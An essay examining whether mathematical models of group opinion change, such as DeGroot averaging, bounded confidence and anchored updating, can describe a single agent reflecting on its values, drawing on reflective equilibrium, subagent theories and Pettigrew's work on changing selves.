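# Whether models of opinion change among people describe one agent reflecting on its own values

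## How opinion models work and what reflecting on one's values involves

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how opinions in a group change as members respond to one another. A modeller represents each member's opinion as a number, sets a rule for how members adjust their numbers in response to others, and applies it in rounds to see whether the group agrees, splits into camps or stays scattered. J. R. P. French published an early model in 1956 to describe power relations in groups. Statisticians, philosophers, sociologists and engineers have since worked on models that build on it.

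In most of these models, group members whose opinions start close together tend to converge. Similarly, a person reflecting on her values may feel pulled between loyalty and fairness, or between what she believed at twenty and what she believes now, and she often ends with less conflict than she began with. Some writers therefore treat reflection as a discussion among the parts of one mind, or among its past, present and future selves. If they are right, one might also expect that an agent whose values start near human values could move the rest of the way toward them by reflecting.

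Whether that follows depends partly on the arithmetic, because even in the models, opinions that start close together do not always merge. It also depends on whether the arithmetic describes anything a person does when she changes her mind about what matters.

### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known rule in 1974. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, puts the idea plainly: in each period everyone replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own opinion and her neighbours', and the weights never change. In symbols,

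x(t+1) = Wx(t).

Here x(t) is the list of all opinions at round t, and W is a square table of weights with one row for each member. The entry in row i and column j is the weight member i gives to member j's opinion when updating. No weight is negative, and each row sums to 1.

For example, two members might start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. The first gives weight 0.7 to her own opinion and 0.3 to his. The second gives weight 0.2 to her opinion and 0.8 to his own. After one round, her opinion is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and his is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. After a second round, they are 0.47 and 0.62. The gap halves each round, from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15, and both opinions approach 0.56.

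That limit is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with a weight of 0.4 on hers and 0.6 on his. It lies above the midpoint of 0.5 because he yields less to her than she yields to him, and it would be the same whichever of them was right. The limit also has to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, because averaging can't produce a number outside the range of its inputs (mathematicians call this range the convex hull).

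Averaging does not always end in agreement. Hegselmann and Krause give the exact condition in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002). A group with fixed weights reaches consensus from every possible starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, any two members both give some weight to the same member, directly or through intermediaries. Four people who form two closed pairs fail this test because neither pair gives any weight to the other, so each settles on its own opinion. Two people who each adopt the other's opinion outright also fail, because they swap opinions every round.

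Weights can also change over time, and the speed of the change can affect whether people reach agreement. Hegselmann and Krause consider a case of "hardening" positions in which one member never changes his opinion and the other gives it less weight each round. If her weight on his opinion shrinks as 1/t (a half at round two, a third at round three and so on), she still ends up agreeing with him. If it shrinks as 1/t², her opinion moves only halfway to his. She gives his opinion some weight in every round of both cases, so continuing to do that is not enough to guarantee agreement.

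### Ignoring distant opinions

People often give no weight at all to views far from their own. Hegselmann and Krause build this into a second rule, bounded confidence, under which each member takes the plain average of all opinions within a fixed distance ε of her own, herself included:

x_i(t+1) = the average of every x_j(t) for which |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε.

Suppose five members hold the opinions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the threshold ε is 0.15. In the first round, the member at 0 averages with the one at 0.1 and moves to 0.05. The member at 0.1 averages with the neighbours on either side and stays at 0.1. The member at 0.2 moves to 0.15, and the upper two meet at 0.75. The lower three are now all within 0.15 of one another, so they meet at 0.1 in the second round. The members have then settled into two groups, at 0.1 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.65, all five would have agreed at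 about 0.35, also in two rounds.

This rule best fits the idea that near neighbours merge, but it gives that idea only qualified support. Suppose six members start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a threshold of 0.2, so that each is within reach of the next. Hegselmann and Krause observe that the group still cannot come together, and working through the rounds by hand shows why. The members at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inward and cluster with the next member. Each cluster then draws the nearer of the two middle members towards it, until the gap between those two exceeds the threshold at the fifth round. The group finishes in two camps, near 0.33 and 0.67. The split is permanent because the two camps can no longer influence each other, even indirectly.

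The size of the threshold largely determines the outcome in bigger groups too. Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 simulated members random starting opinions between 0 and 1. In one run with a threshold of 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. The same starting opinions produced two camps at 0.15 and full consensus at 0.25. They repeated this 50 times at each of 40 thresholds and again found that many opinions gave way to two camps and then to consensus as the threshold rose. When they let members take account of more distant opinions in one direction than in the other, the opinion members eventually agreed on shifted in the favoured direction.

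Hegselmann and Krause also give a theorem showing that, under the basic rule, opinions stop changing after finitely many rounds, whatever the starting opinions. Song, Fontan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* that any two members then either hold exactly the same opinion or differ by more than the threshold. A member who starts within the threshold of another can still end up outside it, because neighbours on her far side also pull on her opinion.

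### Keeping a starting point

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the averaging rule in another way. In their version each member goes on giving some weight to the opinion she started with, however long the discussion lasts:

x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i) × (member i's weighted average of everyone's current opinions).

The number g_i lies between 0 and 1 and measures how firmly member i holds to her starting view. If every g_i is 0, the rule reduces to DeGroot's.

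Even weak anchors can prevent consensus. If the pair who began at 0.2 and 0.8 keep their weights and g is 0.5 for both, they settle at 0.32 and 0.72, closer than they were but permanently 0.4 apart. Even with g at 0.1, they stop at about 0.49 and 0.60. Hegselmann and Krause state the general result that, given enough positive weights, the opinions settle, but they settle on a consensus only if all the members with anchors agreed at the outset.

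If only the first of the pair has an anchor, both end at 0.2, her starting opinion, even though she was the more yielding of the two in the original example. A fixed opinion also pulls others toward it in an example of Friedkin and Johnsen's that Hegselmann and Krause reproduce. Four members start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third attends only to his own opinion and never moves. Without anchors, the other three would all have ended at 75, but the first two members' anchors hold them at 60.

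None of these rules includes a correct answer that opinions could match. Hegselmann and Krause later added one, and Rodrigo (2025) restates their version in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*. Each member gives weight α to a fixed true value τ and the remaining weight to the opinions within her threshold. If α is above zero for every member, however small, all opinions converge to τ. If it is above zero for only some members, the group can stay divided. The weight of an ox at a country fair, one of Rodrigo's examples, plainly has a true value. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether questions about what to value have one, and a modeller who includes τ in a model of such questions assumes that they do.

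### What a person does when she reflects

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May illustrate how people reason by treating like cases alike. In their example, someone thinks it wrong to support cruelty to dogs and cats but buys pork from factory farms without much thought. She notices that these attitudes are hard to reconcile, perhaps because a friend compares factory farming with dog fighting. She looks for a difference that would justify treating the animals differently and suggests that dogs are unusually intelligent. The friend removes that reason by telling her a story about how clever pigs are. She can then change her judgment about the pork, or she can keep it and restrict her principle, say to animals that people have taken into their homes, and see whether she can accept what the narrower principle implies in other cases.

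Experiments suggest that people revise their moral views in both of these ways. Kumar and May describe a study by Horne, Powell and Hummel in which participants tended to agree strongly that, when lives are at stake, one should always take whatever means will save the most. After reading about a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five, they became less confident in that principle. In other experiments, a judgment about one case changes a judgment about another. People who have just said it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others become more likely to say it is also wrong to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Some psychologists call this an irrational effect of question order, but Kumar and May think it more likely that people are trying to be consistent.

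These findings are good evidence that reflection changes people's values, or at least what they say about them, but much weaker evidence about how. Participants' confidence would fall whether they had averaged their principle with their horror at the surgeon or recognised a counterexample. Kumar and May add that this sort of reasoning usually happens with other people, which makes it even harder to isolate what a single mind does alone.

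Such revisions aim at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which an agent's general principles and her judgments about cases fit together. She works toward it by revising each to fit the other, and every principle and judgment is open to change.

John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though Nelson Goodman had already described the justification of logical rules in the same way. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives a very simple example. Someone believes that lying is always wrong but also judges that lying to save a life would not be wrong. They can resolve the conflict by giving up either the principle or the judgment. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe the process as a back and forth between commitments and theory. A few researchers have begun to build formal models of it.

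Something like an anchor appears in this literature too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Catherine Elgin holds that the commitments a person starts with have a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, after which hardly any of them remain. Elgin's view corresponds loosely to setting g above 0, and DePaul's to setting it at 0. The correspondence is loose because, on Elgin's view, a good enough reason can dislodge a starting commitment altogether, whereas an anchor in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule always keeps the same weight.

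The claim that reflection "converges" is also ambiguous. Brun and colleagues distinguish whether one person's reflection leads to a single outcome from whether people who start with different views end up with the same one. An agent's values might settle completely without moving any closer to anyone else's. An agent with nearly human values could therefore reflect without error, reach equilibrium, and end up with values that are no closer to human ones, or even further from them.

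### What it takes to apply the models to one mind

Applying these rules to a single reflecting agent requires specifying what the units are, what the numbers measure, where the weights come from, and what counts as a round of updating. For a group of people, the answers are often obvious enough that modellers barely discuss them.

In a committee, the units that hold opinions are the members, who can be counted. In a mind, the candidates include subagents (parts with their own aims or judgments), time-slices (the person at one moment, with the values she has then), and the separate principles and judgments that a reflective person tries to fit together. I will call any such unit a "perspective".

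The choice matters for the woman who buys pork. If the units are her judgments, one is about dogs and another about pigs, and their average is not an opinion about anything. A part of her that cares about animals and a part that likes bacon can at least have views on the same question. Averaging within one mind is not a new idea in psychology. Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues, in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, trace part of the support for DeGroot's rule to Norman Anderson, who proposed weighted averaging as a "cognitive algebra" by which a mind combines different pieces of information. But pieces of information, unlike perspectives, do not revise themselves in response to one another.

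A separate difficulty is what the numbers measure. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, note that the opinions in the averaging model normally stand for estimates of some quantity, such as a firm's sales or the number of rainy days in a season, so everyone's estimate is in the same units. A number attached to a value might be the probability that an act is wrong, the strength of someone's disapproval, or the sacrifice she would make to prevent it, and one of these can change without the others changing. It is also unsettled which kind of average to use. Martini and colleagues see no purely formal reason to prefer the ordinary weighted average to a weighted geometric one, which multiplies opinions instead of adding them. With the same weights, the pair who started at 0.2 and 0.8 would then agree at about 0.46 instead of 0.56.

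Jia and colleagues interpret the weight a person gives herself as self-confidence, and the weights she gives others as quick, largely automatic responses to the opinions they display. They cite Friedkin's finding that the weight people report giving themselves rises or falls with how much control they had over the outcome of earlier discussions. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who defend averaging as the rational response to disagreement, treat the weights as respect for one another's expertise. Martini and colleagues object that until someone explains how to derive the weights, they are only entries in a matrix. The problem is worse inside one mind, because a strong weight could reflect good judgment or just vividness or habit, and a modeller free to pick the weights can put the consensus anywhere in the range of the inputs.

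A round of updating is easy to picture when people speak in turn. Martini and colleagues reconstruct the argument for repeating it. After one round of averaging, members still disagree with people whose opinions they respect, so they have the same reason to move again. They also give the reply that after a few rounds everyone has taken in all the relevant information, and further rounds mostly benefit the stubborn. For a person alone, a round might be a moment's thought, a night's sleep or the arrival of a new argument. The woman in Kumar and May's example changed her mind after she learned something about pigs. If she had only gone over the same two attitudes again, it is not clear that a second round would have moved her at all.

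## The view that one mind can be modelled as a group of perspectives

Keith Lehrer, who with Carl Wagner had defended averaging the opinions of people who disagree, extended the method from groups to single minds more explicitly than most. In *Rationality as weighted averaging*, Lehrer (1983) offers it to "an individual or group of individuals" and describes it as a way to combine the probabilities of "diverse perspectives or persons".

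The argument begins with the fact that individuals already average their own opinions. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain if a weather front arrives and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't, and she gives the front a 25 per cent chance of arriving. By the laws of probability, she must then give rain a 27.5 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275). This is an average of her two opinions about rain, weighted by how likely she thinks the front is to arrive or not. Lehrer observes that the standard rules for learning from evidence also average in this way, including Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

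Lehrer then extends the method to cases where nobody can state the weights as probabilities of evidence. A doctor might be fairly sure of a diagnosis when she looks at the test results and doubt it when she looks at the patient. She has two perspectives on one question, and perhaps no statement whose probability she could use to decide how far to trust each. Lehrer holds that she can still rationally average them.

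Lehrer applied averaging within a single person, but only to probabilities, such as the chance of rain or illness. This does not directly cover how much someone should value loyalty. *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1983) sets out the same mathematics entirely for groups of people.

Lehrer's later book, *Self-Trust* (1997), also covers desires. It argues that the ability to step back from one's beliefs and desires and evaluate them is uniquely human. A main function of this "metamental ascent" is to resolve conflict, both within a person and between people. Since the same ability deals with both kinds of conflict, there is good reason to look for similarities between them, but this doesn't settle how the ability works. Someone who steps back from two conflicting desires might strike a balance between them, or might decide that one rests on a mistake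 and drop it.

### Wagner's theorem

Lehrer's positive reason for averaging is a theorem of Wagner's. In the theorem, each member of a group assigns probabilities to a list of propositions, exactly one of which is true. In a horse race, for example, the list could have one proposition for each horse, saying that it will win. The group wants a method for combining its members' probabilities into a single set, and Lehrer and Wagner require the method to meet two conditions.

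Irrelevance of alternatives is the condition that the final probability for a horse depends only on the probabilities members gave to that horse, not on how they divided the remainder among the other horses. Zero unanimity is the condition that if every member gives a horse zero probability, its final probability is zero.

If there are at least three horses, the only methods that meet both conditions are weighted averages, with the same weights for every horse:

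p_j = w_1 p_1j + w_2 p_2j + … + w_n p_nj.

Here p_ij is the probability that member i gives to horse j, w_i is that member's weight, and p_j is the final probability for horse j.

Suppose every member moves all her probability on horse B to horse A and leaves the other horses alone. By irrelevance of alternatives, the other horses' final probabilities can't change. By zero unanimity, B's falls to zero. The total must still be 1, so A gains exactly what B lost. Adding each member's probabilities for two horses and then applying the method must therefore give the same result as applying the method to each horse and then adding. Only weighted averages do this without ever producing a negative probability.

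The argument fails with two horses because there is no third to hold fixed. Lehrer and Wagner note that many methods other than averaging then satisfy the conditions. For example, one could replace the plain average m with 3m² − 2m³, which pushes the result toward the nearer extreme. Opinions of 0.6 and 0.8 would then combine to 0.784 instead of 0.7. Much moral reflection is about whether an act is wrong, and the theorem gives no reason to average opinions on a question with only two answers.

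Zero unanimity seems reasonable for parts of a mind as long as the parts' opinions stay fixed, since it would be odd for a person to end up favouring an option that no part of her values. But reflection sometimes leads people to take seriously an idea that no part of them had entertained, and a rule for combining existing opinions doesn't account for this.

Irrelevance of alternatives is harder to judge. Fioravanti (2024), in *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation*, defends a similar condition for budgets, that spending on education shouldn't depend on unrelated views about infrastructure. He proves a version of the theorem for shares instead of probabilities. One of his examples is a household deciding how much of Bob's time should go to laundry, mowing the lawn and shopping. His version also assumes that if everyone agrees on the total going to a category, the result respects that total. Using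 shares brings the theorem closer to values, since people show their priorities partly in how they divide their time and money.

Within one mind, though, options often affect one another. Suppose the woman who buys pork is choosing between pork, eggs and beans for dinner. The part of her that cares about animals gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6 of its support, and the part that likes bacon gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Averaging the two equally gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which puts eggs only slightly ahead. The geometric average, which multiplies opinions, gives pork and beans nothing because each got zero from one part, so eggs get all the support once the shares are rescaled to sum to 1.

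If both parts had given 0.6 to pork and 0.4 to eggs, the multiplying rule would have left eggs at 0.4. The parts' support for eggs is the same in both cases, so the rule violates irrelevance of alternatives. Yet the rule seems to give the better answer in the first case if each zero is a flat refusal. Someone who thinks Wagner's conditions apply to a mind has to deny that one part's refusal can rule out an option by itself.

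Robert Laddaga raised a different objection, that averaging can create connections between events that no member believes in, and Lehrer and Wagner's paper answers it. Suppose a woman in a cheerful mood gives a 0.9 chance to her brother repaying a loan and a 0.9 chance to her getting a job. In a gloomy mood she gives each a 0.1 chance. In both moods she considers the two events unrelated. If she averages the moods equally, each event has a 0.5 chance, but the chance of both is 0.41, not the 0.25 it would be if they were unrelated. On learning that her brother had paid, she would raise her chance of getting the job to 0.82. This would be a mistake unless the repayment were a sign that her cheerful mood was the reliable one.

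Lehrer and Wagner prove that if a method must preserve such shared judgments of independence as well as meet their two conditions, it can only copy a single member's opinions. They drop the requirement, arguing that bettors have no interest in whether "a or b wins" is independent of "b or c wins". They concede in a note that averaging may produce puzzling anomalies in cases such as repeated trials. Their argument is reasonable for a group that needs a set of odds, but less convincing for a person, who has to go on learning from the probabilities she ends up with.

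Even if we accept both conditions, the theorem establishes less than the opinion models need. A weighted average can give one part all the weight and the others none, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that every part influences the result. It also covers only a single act of combining. It gives no reason for the parts to adopt the result as their own opinion or to repeat the process, and repetition produces the convergence in DeGroot's model.

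### Is it inconsistent not to average?

Lehrer also argues that people who refuse to average are averaging anyway, because refusing is equivalent to "assigning everyone else a weight of zero and aggregating". Martini and colleagues quote this wording from his 1981 book with Wagner. A person who enters a discussion presumably thinks the others' opinions are worth something. If she then doesn't change her own opinion at all, she is treating theirs as worthless, which looks like dogmatism.

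The argument may seem stronger for one mind than for a group. A person can dismiss a stranger's opinion more easily than her own sense that she is being disloyal. If she feels moved by that sense but acts as though it doesn't matter, she seems to be in conflict with herself.

Martini and colleagues reply that only someone who already accepts the model has to describe her refusal this way. They cite Thomas Kelly, who argues that a person who disagrees with an equally competent peer needn't revise her belief unless she has independent evidence that she is the one who is wrong. The arithmetic doesn't support Lehrer much either, because someone can give every opinion a positive weight by multiplying opinions instead of taking an ordinary average.

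They do accept part of Lehrer's argument. A reasonable person who says "my estimate is this, but someone whose judgment I trust disagrees" will want to remove the tension. She can do so by changing her estimate or by trusting the other person less. The averaging model always changes the estimate. But people plainly also learn to trust some of their own reactions less. A man who feels disgust at an unfamiliar food may realise that he would have felt the same about anything he hadn't grown up eating, and stop counting the disgust as a reason. He has resolved the conflict by changing a weight, and his final view needn't lie between the two he started with.

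### The same equation with different things in it

In *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, Bradley (2007) sets out the formal problem in general terms, using a table with a row for each perspective and a column for each quantity in dispute. The task is to produce one final row. He says the perspectives might be those of "individuals, social classes, times or states of the world". Richard Pettigrew has since developed the case of different times into a theory of how a person should choose when her values will change.

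A weighted average can be the right formula even when the things being averaged are not reaching an agreement, as with possible states of the world. When a farmer works out the expected value of planting early, she averages the harvests she would get in a wet spring and a dry one, weighted by how likely each is. The formula fits because it is the right way to calculate an expectation, and the harvest figure for each kind of spring stays the same.

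Getting a sensible result by averaging the opinions of a mind's parts doesn't show that the parts influence one another. Bradley, who thinks rational deliberation can't in general be averaging, draws a related distinction for groups. He separates deliberation, which changes what the members think, from aggregation, which can leave every member's opinion as it was. Reflection works like opinion dynamics only if the parts themselves change in response to one another, at rates that someone could in principle measure.

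Some modellers have written down a process of this kind for one person. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) adds to the usual exchange of opinions an introspective process by which each person keeps related beliefs consistent. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Consensus and Disagreement of Heterogeneous Belief Systems in Influence Networks*, show what it does when the person is alone:

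x(t+1) = Cx(t).

This is DeGroot's equation with topics in place of people. Opinions run from −1 for complete rejection to 1 for complete support, and the table C records how far each opinion depends on the others. In one example, someone is certain that space exploration is important (1) and mildly opposed to privatising it (−0.2). His view on importance depends on nothing else, while his view on privatisation depends equally on itself and on his view on importance. His view on privatisation therefore moves from −0.2 to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.85, and approaches complete support without any influence from other people.

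*Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Belief System Dynamics under Logic Constraints* (2018) extends the parallel by making each person's belief about each statement a separate node in one large network. In the model from *Evaluating internal and external dissonance of belief dynamics in social systems* (2024), people try to reduce both the differences among their own beliefs and the differences between their beliefs and their neighbours'. A person's beliefs can settle at a common level even when the neighbours hold opposing ones.

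These are the closest formal models to the idea that a mind settles its conflicts by averaging, but their units are opinions on different topics, not subagents or past selves. C represents how the person thinks one opinion follows from another, and some of its entries can be negative. If the man in the example thought that the importance of space was a reason to keep companies out, with a weight of −0.5 instead of 0.5, his view on privatisation would go from −0.2 to −0.6 and on toward −1. An ordinary average could not produce these values, because it always stays within the range of its inputs. The modellers also choose C so that the opinions will settle. Ye and colleagues say they expect a person left alone to become consistent, and they assume this in their model.

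### Parts that compete, bargain and veto

Writers who divide the mind into subagents mostly describe processes other than averaging. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) draws on a model in which different brain systems send bids for and against actions to the basal ganglia, a region involved in choosing what to do. Strong bids suppress competing ones until one action wins. In Sotala's example, a diner keeps eating because the hunger system's bid is winning. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system makes a much stronger bid and the diner runs. The bids have weights, as opinions do in DeGroot's model, but the weights determine which action wins rather than producing a compromise between eating and running away.

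Sotala also describes "protectors", subagents that can overrule the part of the mind that plans. In his example, Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so one protector makes him agree to everything. When that leaves him no time for himself, another keeps him away from people who might ask for things, and eventually a third makes him too exhausted to do what he has promised. Sotala explains akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, as this kind of disagreement among subagents. A protector can relax if Eric revisits the memories behind it and finds that the old danger has gone. The protector has then learned something about the world rather than moved toward the opinions of the other parts.

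*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* treats preferences as subagents that compete for attention. In its example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member, and the two preferences rarely conflict until his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. He feels guilty about whichever preference loses, and may make up for it later by donating to an animal charity or being warmer toward his relatives. An earlier toy model by the same writer is closer to averaging because it lets an agent act on a mixture of preferences, weighted by its confidence in each. The later post keeps the idea of confidence but makes it depend on the situation and on which preference has gained power over the others.

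A reader commenting on the post adds that such struggles may be lopsided. The morning after a party, the part of someone that wants to get work done has a reason to stop her drinking in future. The part that likes drinking cares little about the future, so it has little reason to defend itself. If that's right, reflection would tend to favour far-sighted motives whatever weights they started with. The reader also points out, though, that plenty of people go on drinking for years.

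In a third kind of account, each part has a veto. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines an agent who will swap a plain pizza for pepperoni or mushroom but will never swap either of those for the other. The agent behaves like a committee of two, one member wanting pepperoni and the other mushroom, who must both approve any change. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences, and suggests that humans behave roughly as such a committee would choose. This doesn't show that the members exist, because any agent with suitable preferences could be represented this way. If they do exist, they can disagree forever without making the agent's behaviour inconsistent.

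Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable this is. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before and sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. He argues that such contracts push a committee toward a single consistent ranking, so that it comes to behave like one agent.

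The argument is a sketch, and it assumes that the members can bind themselves and agree about which offers are likely to come up. It is still a serious rival to averaging, because it also ends in unity but leaves both members' tastes unchanged. John still prefers mushroom to anchovy after signing. A person who reflected this way could become perfectly consistent while the parts of her disagreed as much as before.

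Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every subagent gains from being part of a larger agent. They focus on neural networks, though they also take humans to be made up of conflicting drives. They represent each subagent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, and they take a high probability to mean that the subagent favours the outcome. A subagent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to what happens. They chose this measure because training a language model maximises the same quantity. They prove that combining the subagents' probabilities by ordinary averaging can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. Multiplying the probabilities instead can benefit every subagent, provided there are at least three outcomes.

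For instance, suppose two subagents both assign probability 0.9 to the same outcome. One assigns 0.08 and 0.02 to the other two outcomes, and the other assigns them 0.02 and 0.08. Acting alone, each has a welfare of about −0.375. If they average their probabilities, the favoured outcome stays at 0.9, the other two get 0.05 each, and each subagent's welfare falls to about −0.417. If they multiply their probabilities and rescale, the favoured outcome rises to about 0.918 and each subagent's welfare rises to about −0.360.

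The result depends on treating predictions as preferences, which is more natural for a language model than for a person. It also doesn't cover every set of subagents, since Lee and colleagues construct some that the multiplying rule can't satisfy with any positive weights. But it gives a reason to doubt that Wagner's conditions suit a mind. With three or more outcomes, they require ordinary averaging, which by this measure always leaves some subagent with a reason to object.

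None of these accounts uses bounded confidence, and no one appears to have published a bounded-confidence model of a single agent's values. Teschl and Arlegi's *A Theory of Choice Under Internal Conflict* has some of the parts such a model would need. It gives one person two motivations, each with a most-preferred point on the same scale, and lets the motivations change. But it uses this to explain choices that look inconsistent, and the change does not depend on whether the two points are close enough. People who expect nearby values within one mind to merge as nearby opinions do are therefore mostly carrying the idea over from the group models without writing down the rule.

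A modeller who did write it down would have to explain why distant parts of a mind don't influence each other. This is plausible enough in a group, because people can avoid those they disagree with. But Bob is least able to ignore either of his two preferences at Christmas dinner, when they are hardest to reconcile.

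## The view that a person is a series of selves whose values can be averaged

Bob has both of his preferences at the same Christmas dinner, but a person may hold one set of values at twenty and another at sixty. A decision she makes at twenty can affect her for the rest of her life, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which set of values she should use to make it. He had spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he had seen friends become parents and start to care more about time with their children than about things they used to prefer.

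Standard decision theory doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that a person has a single set of utilities (numbers for how much she values each possible outcome). Under the theory, she should weight each utility by how likely the outcome is if she takes a given action, and choose the action with the highest total.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and the police job hardly any, so with her current values she would find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects police training to make her value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her better than conservation work suits her now.

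### Three answers Pettigrew rejects

One answer is that Aneri's values would stay the same underneath, and only the things that satisfy them would change. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays values the same pleasure all week, and should order chocolate for Friday. Pettigrew accepts this for desserts. For Aneri, though, it would mean accepting any change in her values, however drastic, that left her better satisfied afterwards, and he thinks this gives her current values too little weight. He also imagines a novelist, Chinara, who will badly want to have written a novel while she is writing it but will stop caring once it is done. She never has what she wants while she wants it, so on this view writing the novel does her no good, but Pettigrew thinks she could still rationally write it.

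Another answer is to consult the values a person would like to have. Giang takes everything seriously and wishes he valued frivolity a little more, which gives him a reason to spend time with his less solemn friend Gail. But such wishes can change along with the values they are about. A woman may be glad not to want children, then become a mother and be glad that she does, so that her wishes support whichever values she has at the time. Pettigrew also sees no reason why a person's wishes about her values should always overrule the values themselves. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that readers may want more than the book's few pages on this alternative.

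The last answer is that there is one correct set of values, which each self is trying to estimate. These values would play the role of the true value τ in Hegselmann and Krause's later model, and Aneri would only need her best current estimate of them. Pettigrew considers this assumption implausibly strong. Without it, he argues, a person can't treat her present values as an improved version of her earlier ones, and she has to find a way to be fair to all of them.

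### The proposal

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions on the group's behalf. She uses only her present beliefs, because if she has been reasonable they already take account of what she learned earlier. For utilities, she uses a weighted average:

U(s) = w_1 U_1(s) + w_2 U_2(s) + … + w_n U_n(s).

Here s is one way her life might go, U_i(s) is the utility her self at time i would give it, and w_i is that self's weight. The weights sum to 1, as in DeGroot's rule, but they can differ from one possible life to another. She then chooses the action with the highest expected value of U.

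Pettigrew works through Aneri's case with illustrative numbers. She currently assigns police work a utility of 3 and conservation work a utility of 5. If she joins the police, her utility for police work will rise to 10 and her utility for conservation work will fall to 1. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5 for any α. She should therefore join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights, police work scores 6.5 and conservation work scores 5.

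The utility of 1 plays no part in this. The officer who would look down on conservation work exists only if Aneri joins the police, so her values don't count when evaluating the life in which Aneri doesn't join. In *Prudence for changing selves*, the earlier work that Pettigrew considers closest to his own, Bykvist (2006) similarly concludes that how someone would have felt about a life if she had never led it is irrelevant to whether she should lead it.

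### Why a weighted average

Unlike Wagner's theorem, Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from the idea that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. In one example, one person assigns a utility of 3 to going to the cinema and 6 to playing darts, a second assigns 8 and 9, and a third assigns 6 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is poor because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three people's views.

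If we plot the three views on a graph, with cinema on one axis and darts on the other, they form a triangle, and their weighted averages are the points on or inside it. For any point outside the triangle, there is a point inside that is closer to all three corners, whereas moving a point already inside closer to one corner always moves it farther from another. The same holds for any number of people and activities. Pettigrew concludes that a compromise must be a weighted average.

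The result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions. One is that two people are further apart if they rank a pair of options in opposite orders. A critic could reject one of the conditions, or reject the aim of staying close to every view. That aim is sensible for someone who has to act for several parties with equal standing, but less obviously so for someone who suspects that one of her earlier selves was mistaken.

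Pettigrew also answers Laddaga's objection that averaging creates connections between events that nobody believes are connected. Suppose a coin has either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, and someone thinks the two equally likely. The arithmetic is the same as for the cheerful and gloomy moods, but here the connection is justified. Seeing one head should make her more confident of another, because it is evidence about the coin's bias, even though she is certain that one toss doesn't affect the next. This is a good answer when, as with the coin, one of the opinions being averaged is right and the evidence can show which.

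### How much each self should count

Since almost any choice can be justified by giving suitable weights to a person's different selves, much depends on how the person sets those weights. Pettigrew finds few rational requirements on them, and offers considerations the person might take into account.

A person's future selves have a claim on her decisions because they will live with the results. In a 2021 Open for Debate blog post summarising his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes respecting this claim as close to a moral duty.

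Giving weight to past selves' values is more controversial. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly based on what he wanted ten years ago. One possible counterexample is Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. If his past values count for nothing, it seems he should send for one. Pettigrew doesn't think the case refutes Brandt, because Bill's values probably haven't changed and he is tempted to act against them out of terror.

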